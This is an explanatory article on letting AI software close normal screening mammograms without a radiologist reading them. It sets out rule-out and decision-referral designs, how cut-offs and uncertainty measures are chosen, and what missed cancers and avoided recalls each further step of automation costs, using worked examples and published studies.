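# Autonomous AI rule-out of normal mammograms and decision-referral designs

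## What does it mean for AI to close a mammogram as normal?

Breast cancer screening uses regular breast X-rays, called mammograms, to find tumours while they are still small in women who have no symptoms. Radiologists, doctors who specialise in medical images, read the mammograms and decide who needs further tests. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* strongly recommend organised programmes, in which a health service invites every woman in a given age band. Since about 2018, several research groups have proposed handing part of the reading to artificial intelligence (AI). In one proposal, called rule-out, software gives each exam an AI score, which is higher when cancer is more strongly suspected, and reports the low-scoring exams as normal without any radiologist reading them. Exams that the AI alone reports as normal are called closed,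 and those it passes to one or more radiologists are called referred.

When software closes a woman's exam as normal, what she gains or loses depends on how the exam would otherwise have been handled. In most of Europe, it would have gone through a fairly elaborate routine.

### One mammogram through double reading

BreastScreen Norway, a national programme, invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. A radiographer takes two images of each breast from different angles. Two radiologists independently read the images and score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If both give only 1s, the woman gets a normal result and is invited again two years later. A score of 2 or more from either radiologist sends the exam to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall her for further tests.

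This arrangement of two readings and a consensus step is called double reading. Some programmes use arbitration instead of a consensus meeting. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) note in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that most organised programmes in Europe work in one of these two ways. They report that in Norway in 2024, 7.2% of exams went to consensus, 3.2% led to a recall and 0.63% led to a cancer diagnosis.

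A recalled woman has further tests before any diagnosis. In Germany these can include ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging or tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin slices. If cancer is still suspected, a doctor takes a tissue sample (a biopsy) and a pathologist examines it. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023. Out of every 1,000 women, about 118 had their exam discussed at consensus, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had breast cancer. Roughly six in seven recalled women therefore did not have breast cancer.

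### The accuracy measures, on 10,000 invented women

Suppose 10,000 women attend one round of screening. Sixty of them have a cancer that a mammogram can show. The radiologists recall 300 women, and 48 of those have cancer.

The recall rate is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%. The 48 cancers found after recall are called screen-detected cancers, and the detection rate is 4.8 per 1,000 women. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening catches, here 48 of 60, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening does not recall. The radiologists recalled 252 of these 9,940 women, leaving 9,688, so specificity is 97.5%. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (Lång, Dustler and colleagues, 2020) covers a real group of about the same size in Malmö, Sweden, with 9,581 double-read exams that included 68 screen-detected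 cancers and 187 false positives.

Twelve of the 60 cancers remain. Suppose eight of them cause a lump or some other symptom before the next invitation, while the other four cause none before the next screening round. Suppose ten further tumours, invisible or absent on the day of the exam, grow fast enough to cause symptoms within the two years. The eight and the ten are all interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Interval cancers therefore include both oversights and new disease, a distinction that Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also draws. The invented rate of 1.8 per 1,000 is close to the rate in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported reading. Women in that trial who had ordinary double reading had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, according to HealthDay's *AI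 supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

In a real cohort, nobody knows how many cancers were present at screening, the figure set at 60 in the invented example. Researchers can count the screen-detected cancers and the interval cancers, and they usually treat that sum as the total. In the example, this gives a sensitivity of 48 out of 66, or 73%, although the radiologists caught 80% of the cancers present. Epocrates' *AI assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports that double reading in MASAI had a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5%.

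Measured sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. A study that counts cancers for 12 months after the exam will find fewer interval cancers than one that counts for 24, so its radiologists will look more sensitive. This is one reason to be careful when comparing Europe with the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Taylor, Monga and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, cite American figures of 86.9% for sensitivity and 88.9% for specificity. Among the 9,940 healthy women, a specificity of 88.9% means about 1,100 needless recalls, compared with about 150 at 98.5%.

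Many simulations of AI on stored mammograms use a third total, which counts only screen-detected cancers. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) uses this total with German data, so two readers together find 100% of the cancers by definition. If the first radiologist in the invented cohort flagged 42 cancers, her sensitivity would be 87.5% using this total (42 of 48) and 70% using all visible cancers (42 of 60). Such a test set also contains no cancers that both radiologists missed, so the AI can neither miss such a cancer nor get credit for finding it.

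### Why the normal exams are the target

Double reading of the 10,000 women takes 20,000 readings, and 19,880 of them are for women without a detectable cancer. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) report in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* that over 99% of screening mammograms are cancer-free. In their archive of 114,229 exams from San Francisco, only 864 women had a cancer diagnosis within a year. Norway, where two readers check each exam, needed nearly half a million readings for about 247,000 exams in 2024. Radiologists are scarce in many screening countries, and Eisemann and colleagues expect the workload to grow because recent guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies.

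Suppose an AI system closes 5,000 of the 10,000 exams, and three of the closed exams contain a detectable cancer. Radiologists would have recalled one of those three women and missed the other two. The caseload reduction, the share of exams that radiologists no longer read, is 50%, which saves 10,000 readings. One woman who would have been diagnosed gets a normal result instead. Some healthy women avoid a needless recall because no radiologist reads their exams. Cancer is also more common in the exams that radiologists still read, at 57 in 5,000 compared with 60 in 10,000 before. That may help radiologists find it, because the rarity of cancer is one of the reasons they overlook visible tumours, as Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*.

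The rarity of cancer also makes rule-out look safer than it is. Three cancers in 5,000 closed exams is an error rate of 0.06%, but it is also 5% of all the detectable cancers. A system with no skill that closed half the exams at random would leave 30 cancers among them, yet 99.4% of its closed exams would be free of cancer. *AI can trim mammography workload for radiologists* (Ridley, 2019) reported on software that could remove 91% of negative exams from radiologists' workload, while 99% of the exams it called negative were free of cancer. In that test 1% of the women had cancer, so closing exams at random would also have achieved 99%. The useful figures are the number of cancers among the closed exams and how many of those a radiologist would have caught.

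### The designs, in order of autonomy

Proposals differ in how much the software may do before a person looks at the mammogram. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) sorted 13 studies by a similar criterion in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, which covers most of the designs below under more technical names.

| Design | Low AI score | Middle AI score | High AI score | Exams that no radiologist reads |
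|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tag only | Radiologists read, with the tag in view | Radiologists read | Radiologists read, sometimes with a warning | None |
| Rule-out | AI closes the exam | One or two radiologists read | One or two radiologists read | Low scores |
| Decision referral | AI closes the exam | One or two radiologists read | AI recalls the woman, or warns the radiologist | Low scores; high scores too if the AI recalls by itself |
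| Standalone AI | AI decides | AI decides | AI decides | All |

The German sites that Eisemann and colleagues studied used the most cautious design. Their software, Vara MG from the Berlin company Vara, tagged exams that looked highly unsuspicious as "normal", but radiologists still read them. Labelling low-score exams as normal is called normal triaging, whether or not anyone still reads them. The software also had a safety net. If a radiologist called a highly suspicious exam normal, a warning appeared with the suspect region marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

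Radiologists still read the exams that the software tagged as normal, so the German data give some idea of what their reading added. In the group with AI support, the software tagged 154,891 exams as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of these to consensus and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. If the software had closed all the tagged exams, screening would have missed those 20 cancers but spared almost 1,900 women without cancer a recall. Reasonable people can disagree about whether that trade-off is acceptable.

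In a rule-out design, AI closes some exams as normal and refers the rest to radiologists. Two radiologists can then read each referred exam, as in ordinary European practice, or just one can. Using one reader saves more work, but a study that tests both changes together cannot separate any loss caused by closing exams from any loss caused by removing the second reader.

Decision referral adds a second cut-off near the top of the scale, so that the AI decides the confident cases at both ends and refers those in between to radiologists. The term covers two arrangements. In some simulations, the software recalls high-scoring women automatically. Leibig and colleagues, who named the approach, intended that in practice the radiologist would first read the high-scoring exam without seeing the AI result, and that a "safety net" warning would appear only if she called it normal. Their calculation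 assumed that radiologists would accept every warning, which gives the same result as automatic recall. In a clinic the results differ because radiologists reject some warnings. Eisemann and colleagues counted 2,233 warnings shown and 1,077 accepted.

Wrong decisions at the top and bottom of the scale also have different consequences. If software recalls a healthy woman, doctors examine her and find that she is healthy. If it closes the exam of a woman with cancer, she is not examined further until she notices a symptom or receives her next screening invitation.

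Standalone AI, in which the software decides on every exam and refers none to a radiologist, has so far been used mainly as a benchmark. Sossavi and colleagues left it out of their pooled results because it has no direct counterpart in clinical use.

The table omits two popular designs because a human still reads every exam in them. In one, the AI replaces the second radiologist. In the other, which MASAI used, the AI score determines whether one or two radiologists read the exam. Both designs can greatly reduce the number of readings, and people often cite their results to support automation in general, but neither tests letting AI close exams without a human reading.

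### Where the idea came from

Since the late 1990s, radiologists have used older programs, known as computer-aided detection, that mark suspicious spots on mammograms for them to check. Taylor and colleagues report that by 2016 American clinics used these programs on 92% of screening mammograms, with little or no gain in accuracy. The programs didn't reduce the amount of reading either. Kyono, Gilbert and van der Schaar (2018), in *MAMMO*, cite a 20% increase in the time per patient.

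Kyono and colleagues wanted some patients to bypass the radiologist. They trained one neural network to diagnose cancer and a second to predict whether the first would be right about a given patient. The second network had to send as few patients as possible to a radiologist, while the combined system missed no more cancers and raised no more false alarms than radiologists who read everything. This was in effect already decision referral, since the software could diagnose cancer, as well as clear normal patients, without a radiologist. Their data came from an unusual group of 8,162 British patients, mostly women who had already been recalled, and one in five of the group had cancer. A second version, described in Ridley's 2019 report, closed only negative exams.

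Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues published their feasibility study in April 2019, using version 1.4.0 of Transpara, a commercial system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. They took about 2,650 exams, 653 of them with cancer, which 101 radiologists had already scored in nine earlier experiments. For every exam at or below a chosen AI score, they replaced the radiologists' scores with the lowest possible value, as if the software had closed the exam, and then recalculated the radiologists' accuracy. A cut-off of 5 on the ten-point scale removed 47% of all exams and 7% of the exams with cancer. They called for tests in real screening because their collection had a far higher share of cancers than a screening population and came partly from ordinary clinics. They also suggested a more cautious use of the score, to choose between single and double reading.

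Also in 2019, Yala and colleagues ran a similar simulation on consecutive American screening exams in *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms*, with radiologists skipping the exams that the model had triaged as cancer-free. The review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 study by a Swedish team under Dembrower with two work streams, one in which no radiologist read the mammograms of women with low scores, and another in which women with high scores got extra imaging after two radiologists had cleared them. In 2022, Leibig and colleagues combined the use of low and high scores in a study funded by Vara, which also made the software.

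All of these studies used stored images, so the software did not affect any woman's result. It did affect results in AITIC, a Spanish trial. The trial enrolled 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024 and compared standard double reading with a partly autonomous approach in which radiologists did not read low-risk exams, according to AuntMinnie's 2026 article *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

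## How does the system decide which mammograms to refer to a radiologist?

Every design in which AI closes exams uses a neural network to turn the images into an AI score and a short rule to turn that score into an action, such as referring the exam to a radiologist. The rule determines how many women receive a result that no radiologist has checked.

### From four images to one score

The network gives each of the exam's four images, or each suspicious region within them, a number that rises with the suspicion of cancer. The software then combines these numbers into one score for the whole exam, often by taking the highest. In the Swedish reader study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the commercial program Insight MMG scored each image from 0 to 100, and the highest of the four scores became the exam's score. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues,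 2026) uses the same method so that an exam stays with the radiologists if any one of its images looks suspicious.

Products score mammograms on different scales. Transpara's ran from 1 to 10 in the 2019 feasibility study, while the software that Leibig and colleagues tested gave scores between 0 and 1. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing which program and version produced it.

### Two cut-offs and three exams

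Write *s* for the exam's score on a scale from 0 to 1, *L* for the lower cut-off and *U* for the upper one. The rule for decision referral is:

- if *s* < *L*, the AI closes the exam as normal;
- if *L* ≤ *s* ≤ *U*, the AI refers the exam to one or more radiologists;
- if *s* > *U*, the AI treats the exam as positive, and either recalls the woman or warns a radiologist who has called the exam normal.

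Here are three invented exams, with *L* = 0.05 and *U* = 0.95.

| Exam | Right breast | Left breast | *s* | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.03 | 0.03 | The AI closes the exam |
| B | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.31, 0.04 | 0.31 | A radiologist reads the exam |
| C | 0.98, 0.91 | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.98 | The AI treats the exam as positive |

Three of the four images in exam B score below *L*, but the fourth scores 0.31, which is enough for the system to refer the exam to a radiologist. The radiologist has to determine whether that score comes from a harmless overlap of tissue or from a small tumour that shows from only one angle.

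The other designs are special cases of the same rule. If *U* = 1, no exam can score above the upper cut-off, so the design is plain rule-out. If *L* = *U*, practically no exams fall between the cut-offs, so the AI works standalone.

### Fixing the cut-offs on validation data

Developers choose *L* and *U* after training the network, using validation exams that were not part of the training data. Leibig and colleagues divided the women from six German screening sites into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for the final test. For each pair of cut-offs, they calculated the sensitivity and specificity on the validation exams if the AI decided those scoring below *L* or above *U* and the radiologists' recorded decisions stood for the rest. They looked for the pair that raised sensitivity the most without lowering specificity below the radiologists' own. With the pair they chose, 97%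 of cancers scored above *L* and 98% of normal exams scored below *U*.

Those percentages are exact only for the validation data. Suppose a developer has 200 cancers and sets *L* just above the six lowest scores, so that 97% of the cancers score above it. Even if the true figure is 97% and nothing about the women or the machines has changed, chance will put between two and eleven cancers below *L* in about 19 out of 20 samples of 200 new cancers, leaving between 94.5% and 99% above it.

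The problem gets worse with fewer cancers. Shafie and colleagues looked for a cut-off with at least 98% of cancers above it, using a fifth of the 5,997 exams they had from a Canadian screening programme. That fifth held about 30 cancers. Missing one would have left only 96.7% above the cut-off, so they had to set it below the lowest-scoring cancer. On the remaining exams, their standard network still fell short of 98% with this cut-off, and a second cut-off aimed at 95% also missed its target. Their networks were weak, but a strong network would also have had only about 30 cancers for setting the cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random exam with cancer scores higher than a random exam without, was about 0.72 for their networks and roughly 0.95 for the German software.

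Shafie and colleagues addressed this by recalculating the cut-off during training and penalising the network whenever a cancer scored close to it. The improved version ruled out about 950 of 4,797 test exams, and the published figures are consistent with one cancer among them. Given so few cases, they also calculated an upper limit for the true rate. At 99% confidence, it was 0.70% of the exams ruled out, or between six and seven cancers in 950.

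Sensitivity can change by chance, but also because a new X-ray machine, an update to its image processing or a different mix of women shifts all the scores at once. Leibig and colleagues set a single cut-off to match the radiologists' sensitivity. With that cut-off, the system's sensitivity was 1.5 percentage points below the radiologists' in new women from the same sites, which could be chance, and 2.6 points below at two new sites. The usual answer is to set the cut-offs again with local exams, as Shafie and colleagues did when they applied a network trained on American and Australian exams in the Canadian programme.

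Vara (2026) announced in September that it had obtained European certification for software that closes exams without a radiologist. The company says that a monitoring system sets the operating point for each site, tracks changes in equipment and daily performance, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if the signals leave defined limits. This is sensible engineering, but so far the only public description is the company's own. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the main study behind the certificate, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, tested AI-supported reading rather than autonomous reading.

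### Is a low score the same as a confident one?

The two-cut-off rule assumes that a score near 0 or 1 indicates high confidence and a score in the middle indicates doubt. There are reasons to be wary of this assumption.

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of cancer. For example, 2% of all exams that score 0.02 should turn out to have cancer. Many networks produce scores that are not calibrated. Shafie and colleagues trained their network on batches in which one in four images showed cancer, whereas about one in forty of the Canadian exams did. They therefore treated the outputs as scores and did not claim they were probabilities.

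Poor calibration does not change the order of the exams. If the software halved every score, a developer could halve *L* too, and the AI would close exactly the same exams. Problems arise when someone reads a score of 0.02 as a 2% risk, or uses the same cut-off in a screening programme where cancer is more or less common.

Good calibration doesn't make a program useful either. In the invented cohort of 10,000 women, 60 had a detectable cancer. A program that gave every woman a score of 0.006 would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish the women with cancer from the rest. Calibration describes groups of exams, but a radiologist deciding whether to trust the AI wants to know about the individual exam.

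Neural networks also tend to be overconfident, giving scores near 0 or 1 to images they often misclassify. Some researchers therefore calculate a separate uncertainty estimate. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the network many times and switches off a different random part each time. Suppose three runs on one image give 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02, while three runs on another give 0.01, 0.40 and 0.08. The first run gives both images a very low score, but the second image's score depends heavily on which parts of the network are switched off.

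There are several ways to turn such runs into one number. A simple one takes the mean score *m* and calculates its entropy:

*H*(*m*) = −*m* log₂ *m* − (1 − *m*) log₂ (1 − *m*)

Entropy is 0 when the mean is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 1 when the mean is 0.5. The first image has a mean of 0.023 and an entropy of 0.16, while the second has a mean of 0.163 and an entropy of 0.64. With an uncertainty cut-off of 0.5, the first image could stay with the AI and the second would go to a radiologist.

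### The Dutch test of AI that reads only when confident

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested this idea in "AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident" (*Radiology*, August 2025). Verboom, Kroes and colleagues had already compared two uncertainty measures for the same purpose in *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*. The 2025 study used 41,469 exams from 15,522 women screened in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, with 332 screen-detected and 34 interval cancers, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

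*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* uses a noncommercial program that marks suspicious regions, scores each one with a second network and combines the results into an exam score from 1 to 100. The researchers tried eight measures of uncertainty, some from Monte Carlo dropout and some from the program's ordinary output. Two radiologists read any exam whose uncertainty is above a cut-off, whatever its score. For the other exams, a cut-off on the score alone determines whether the woman is recalled or gets a normal result.

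The researchers used half of the exams to choose the cut-offs and the other half to test them. They looked for the smallest share of exams that radiologists could read while the AI and the radiologists together still found at least as many cancers as double reading and recalled no more women. Three of the eight measures met both conditions. The best was the entropy of the mean score of the most suspicious region.

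| Strategy | Exams radiologists read | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI when certain, otherwise double reading | 61.9% | 23.7 | 6.6 |
| Standalone AI | None | 52.8 | Similar |
| AI closes low scores, uncertainty ignored | 91.1% | Similar | Similar |

The 332 screen-detected cancers in 41,469 exams would be 8.0 per 1,000, but the rate given for double reading is 6.7, and neither summary of the study explains the difference.

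Two of the published examples show how the rule works. A 67-year-old woman with an invasive cancer had an AI score of 40, too low for recall, but her uncertainty value was 0.86, so her exam would have gone to the radiologists, who had both flagged it at the time. A 52-year-old woman had a score of 30 and an uncertainty value of 0.57, which counted as certain. Hers was the only screen-detected cancer the AI would have missed among exams classed as certain. It was a ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, and the first of her two radiologists had also called the exam normal.

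Cancer was about as common among exams the AI was certain about (9.8 per 1,000) as among the uncertain ones (8.6 per 1,000), because the AI was also certain about many exams with cancer. Of all the women recalled, 19% would have been recalled by the AI alone. RSNA quotes Verboom as suggesting that people may find the approach more acceptable if radiologists also review those exams. Women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result and so to have radiologists read their mammograms.

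The difference between 61.9% and 91.1% may not be due to uncertainty estimates alone, because the two strategies also let the AI make different decisions. Under the score-only strategy, the AI could only close exams. In a simulation that replays the radiologists' old decisions, closing exams can lose cancers but never add any, so a strict condition on cancer detection leaves very few exams to close. The uncertainty strategy also let the AI recall women, including some whose cancers the radiologists had missed, and those extra detections could offset cancers lost elsewhere. A score with two cut-offs would have been a fairer comparison. The uncertainty measure is itself calculated from a score and is lowest when that score is near 0 or 1, so the difference might have been much smaller.

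The uncertainty estimate also covers only the network that scores the regions, so it gives no warning if the program fails to mark a tumour. All the exams came from one screening unit with one manufacturer's machines.

Uncertainty estimates can be used more cautiously, as advice. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an American system that shows radiologists whether the AI's positive or negative result is reliable, or whether they should rely on their own judgement. Sensitivity was about 95% with this system, compared with 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% without AI. A third of the exams that unassisted readers called normal had cancer, so the test set must have contained a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does, and the figures are weak evidence of how the system would perform there.

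### Learning when to defer

The idea of a machine that leaves some cases undecided is much older than AI mammography. In 1957 C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, asked when such a machine should reject a character instead of classifying it, and he published a general treatment in 1970. For screening, let *p* be the probability of cancer, and assign a penalty of 1 to every wrong decision and a penalty of *c*, less than 0.5, to every referral. The average penalty is then *p* for closing the exam, 1 − *p* for recalling the woman, and *c* for referral. It is lowest if the system closes the exam when *p* < *c*, recalls the woman when *p* > 1 − *c*, and refers the exam when *p* is in between.

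Chow's reject option is the two-cut-off rule with *L* = *c* and *U* = 1 − *c*. At *c* = 0.1, the AI closes exams with *p* below 0.1 and recalls women with *p* above 0.9. These cut-offs are unsuitable for screening because missing a cancer is far worse than recalling a healthy woman, and weighting the two errors accordingly moves both cut-offs. Chow showed that no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections, provided that *p* is the true probability, so the result depends on calibration.

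Chow's rule also gives every referral the same penalty, even though radiologists are better at reading some exams than others. In learned deferral, a second model learns from past cases to predict whether the AI or the radiologist is more likely to be right about a given exam. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel developed this approach in *Predict Responsibly* in 2018.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues applied it to medical images in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). Their system, CoDoC, is an add-on to an existing AI product and needs only the score from that product. To set it up, a hospital collects exams for which it knows the AI score, the clinician's decision and whether the patient had the disease. CoDoC then works out the gain or loss from handing an exam to the clinician at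 each level of the score.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 exams, 600 are from women with cancer. One band of low scores, which the AI alone would call normal, contains 20,000 healthy women and six with cancer. The radiologists recalled four of the six and 300 of the healthy women. Referring this band would raise sensitivity by 4/600, or 0.7 percentage points, and lower specificity by 300/99,400, or 0.3 points. If the screening programme weights both measures equally, CoDoC refers the band. A lower band contains 30,000 healthy women and one with cancer. The radiologists recalled her and 300 of the others. Referring this band would raise sensitivity by only 0.2 points and lower specificity by the same 0.3 points, so CoDoC leaves these exams to the AI.

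When the data include few cancers, these counts are unreliable, and many cut-offs can look equally good. CoDoC therefore smooths the counts across neighbouring scores before comparing them. Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with the plain search for cut-offs that Leibig's team had used. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, and CoDoC did better on a small one.

The table gives sensitivity first and specificity second, both in per cent.

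| Mammography data | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, double reading, set for sensitivity | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 |
| UK, double reading, set for specificity | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US community centre, one reader, set for sensitivity | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 56.9 / 87.5 |
| New York hospital, one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |

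The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. That long follow-up is one reason sensitivity looks so low. In the setting that favoured specificity, recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 and the average number of readings per exam from 2.1 to 0.7. The study's headline claim is 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%.

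The setting that favoured sensitivity lowered specificity by one percentage point compared with double reading, or about ten more needless recalls per 1,000 women. Dvijotham and colleagues described its specificity as non-inferior, using a margin of five percentage points. These results were all calculated from stored exams, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical.

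### When can referral improve on the radiologist?

In these simulations, radiologists make the same decisions on referred exams as they did before. Any change in accuracy must therefore come from the exams the AI keeps. Let *a* be the number of cancers that the AI flags among the kept exams, *r* the number that radiologists would have recalled among the same exams, and *C* the number of cancers in the whole cohort. The change in sensitivity is

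(*a* − *r*) / *C*

and the change in specificity follows in the same way from the false alarms. For the combination to beat the radiologist, the AI must beat the radiologist on the exams it keeps. Its average over all exams doesn't matter. The New York hospital is a striking example: the AI alone was far worse than the radiologists on both measures, yet the combination kept their sensitivity and raised specificity by more than six points. The test set held only about 30 cancers, so I would put little weight on the exact sensitivity.

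Under plain rule-out, the AI flags none of the exams it closes, so *a* is zero and sensitivity can only stay the same or fall. In the invented cohort, radiologists would have recalled one of the women with cancer whose exams the AI closed, so sensitivity falls by 1/60, or 1.7 percentage points. Adding an upper cut-off can raise sensitivity instead. If 20 of the other cancers score above *U* and radiologists would have recalled 17 of those women, *a* is 20 and *r* is 18, so sensitivity rises by 2/60, or 3.3 points.

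A high AUC on the exams the AI keeps is weak evidence for this condition unless the study also measures radiologists on the same exams, because exams with extreme scores tend to be easy for both. The Dutch team made this comparison. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the certain exams, against 0.87 on the uncertain ones. On the certain exams, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading, a difference that could be due to chance. On that evidence, the AI roughly matched two radiologists on the exams it kept, which is enough to save work but not to find more cancers. Leibig and colleagues used a less demanding comparison, between their software and a single radiologist.

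Referral can also add little when the AI is already very accurate. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and it improved three of them. For the two strongest, they allowed CoDoC up to ten separate score ranges to refer and even trained it on the test data, but it still added almost nothing because there was hardly any range of scores in which the radiologists did better than the AI.

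## Where should the cut-off be set, and what does each further step of automation cost?

Raising the lower cut-off *L* saves reading time by closing more exams, but more cancers are missed. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of closed exams that are free of cancer, is a poor guide to where to set *L*, because closing exams at random would already give an NPV of 99.4% when 60 women in 10,000 have cancer.

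Bernstein and colleagues scored 114,229 San Francisco exams with AI and worked out what would have happened at dozens of cut-offs. Raising the share of exams closed from 10% to 90% lowered the NPV only from 99.97% to 99.62%, but it raised the number of closed exams with a cancer that radiologists had found from 2 to 269.

### Gross, net and adjusted omission rates

The exams dated from 2006 to 2023. Radiologists had recalled 716 of the 864 women with cancer, and the other 148 were diagnosed within a year of a normal result. Bernstein and colleagues scored the exams with version 0.5.0 of Mirai, an open-source neural network, and assumed the software would rule out cancer in every exam at or below a chosen score. They then calculated three error rates.

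The gross false omission rate is the share of closed exams that contain a cancer, or one minus the NPV. The net rate counts only the cancers that radiologists had recalled, since they would have missed the others anyway. The adjusted net rate also offsets these with cancers that radiologists used to miss among the referred exams but might find once they have fewer exams to read.

Suppose the software closes *n* exams. Among them are *e* cancers that radiologists had recalled and *m* that they had missed. The referred exams hold *h* more missed cancers, and radiologists now find a share *f* of those. Then:

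- gross rate = (*e* + *m*) / *n*
- net rate = *e* / *n*
- adjusted rate = (*e* − *f h*) / *n*

| | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams closed | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers radiologists had recalled | 30 | 141 |
| Missed cancers among referred exams | 129 | 66 |
| Gross rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Adjusted rate, *f* = 30% | −0.02% | 0.14% |

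At a cut-off of 0.20, radiologists would lose 141 cancers in the closed exams. If they found 30% of the 66 cancers they had missed in the other exams, they would gain 20, for a net loss of 121. At 0.05, the same calculation gives 30 cancers lost and 39 gained, a net gain of nine, which Bernstein and colleagues round to zero and describe as no additional missed cancers.

No source in the archive establishes the value of *f*. Bernstein and colleagues call the 30% value hypothetical and also tried 10%, 50% and 70%. The table below gives the highest cut-off they list at which gains at least equal losses.

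| Assumed *f* | Highest cut-off without a net loss | Exams closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None |
| 10% | 0.03 | 21% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 53% |

The share of exams that the software can close without reducing the number of cancers found therefore depends on a guess about how radiologists would behave. The calculation also uses the same *f* at every cut-off. Among the exams that radiologists still read, the share with cancer rises from 0.8% to only 1.1% at a cut-off of 0.05, but to 2.2% at 0.20. If radiologists overlook tumours because they are rare, an *f* of 30% is less plausible at 0.05, and the safety of that cut-off depends on it.

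Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a reader experiment to measure *f* and then set the cut-off where the adjusted rate is zero. This is a reasonable use of the framework, but nobody has yet measured *f*.

### What the next step costs

Bernstein and colleagues chose the 0.20 cut-off because it maximized Youden's J, a standard statistic that equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. At that cut-off, Mirai had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 75%.

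Youden's J gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. In this archive, one point of sensitivity is about nine women with cancer, while one point of specificity is about 1,130 healthy women. J peaks at the score where an exam has an average chance of cancer. Setting the cut-off there therefore means closing every exam whose score indicates a below-average risk, a rule few screening programmes would knowingly adopt. The 141 cancers lost at this cut-off are a fifth of all those the radiologists found, even though the net rate is only 0.17%.

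An average over all closed exams also doesn't show how quickly missed cancers increase as the software closes more exams. The software closes the exams it rates lowest-risk first, so each further step adds riskier ones. Subtracting each row of the published results from the next gives the additional missed cancers at each step.

| Step in the cut-off | Further exams closed | Cancers lost that radiologists had recalled | Lost per 10,000 further exams | Needless recalls avoided | Needless recalls avoided per cancer lost |
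|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | 41,127 | 30 | 7 | 2,444 | 81 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 22,800 | 45 | 20 | 1,665 | 37 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 21,293 | 66 | 31 | 1,694 | 26 |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 17,356 | 128 | 74 | 1,726 | 13 |

Closing exams between 0.05 and 0.10 misses nearly three times as many cancers per exam as closing those below 0.05. Above 0.20, the software closes exams in which radiologists had found 74 cancers per 10,000, more than the 63 per 10,000 they found in the whole archive.

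These figures come from Mirai, which was built to predict a woman's risk of cancer, not to detect a tumour on the image. It also received only two-dimensional mammograms, while the radiologists had tomosynthesis for some of the women. A good detector should miss fewer cancers at each step. Each further step would still miss more than the one before, because any score that ranks exams sensibly gives the lowest scores to those least likely to show cancer.

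Mirai's scores are far too high to be read as probabilities. Only eight of the 1,430 exams that scored between 0.19 and 0.20 were from patients with cancer. The data come from a single health system, and the 12-month follow-up leaves out cancers diagnosed later.

### How many needless recalls is one cancer worth?

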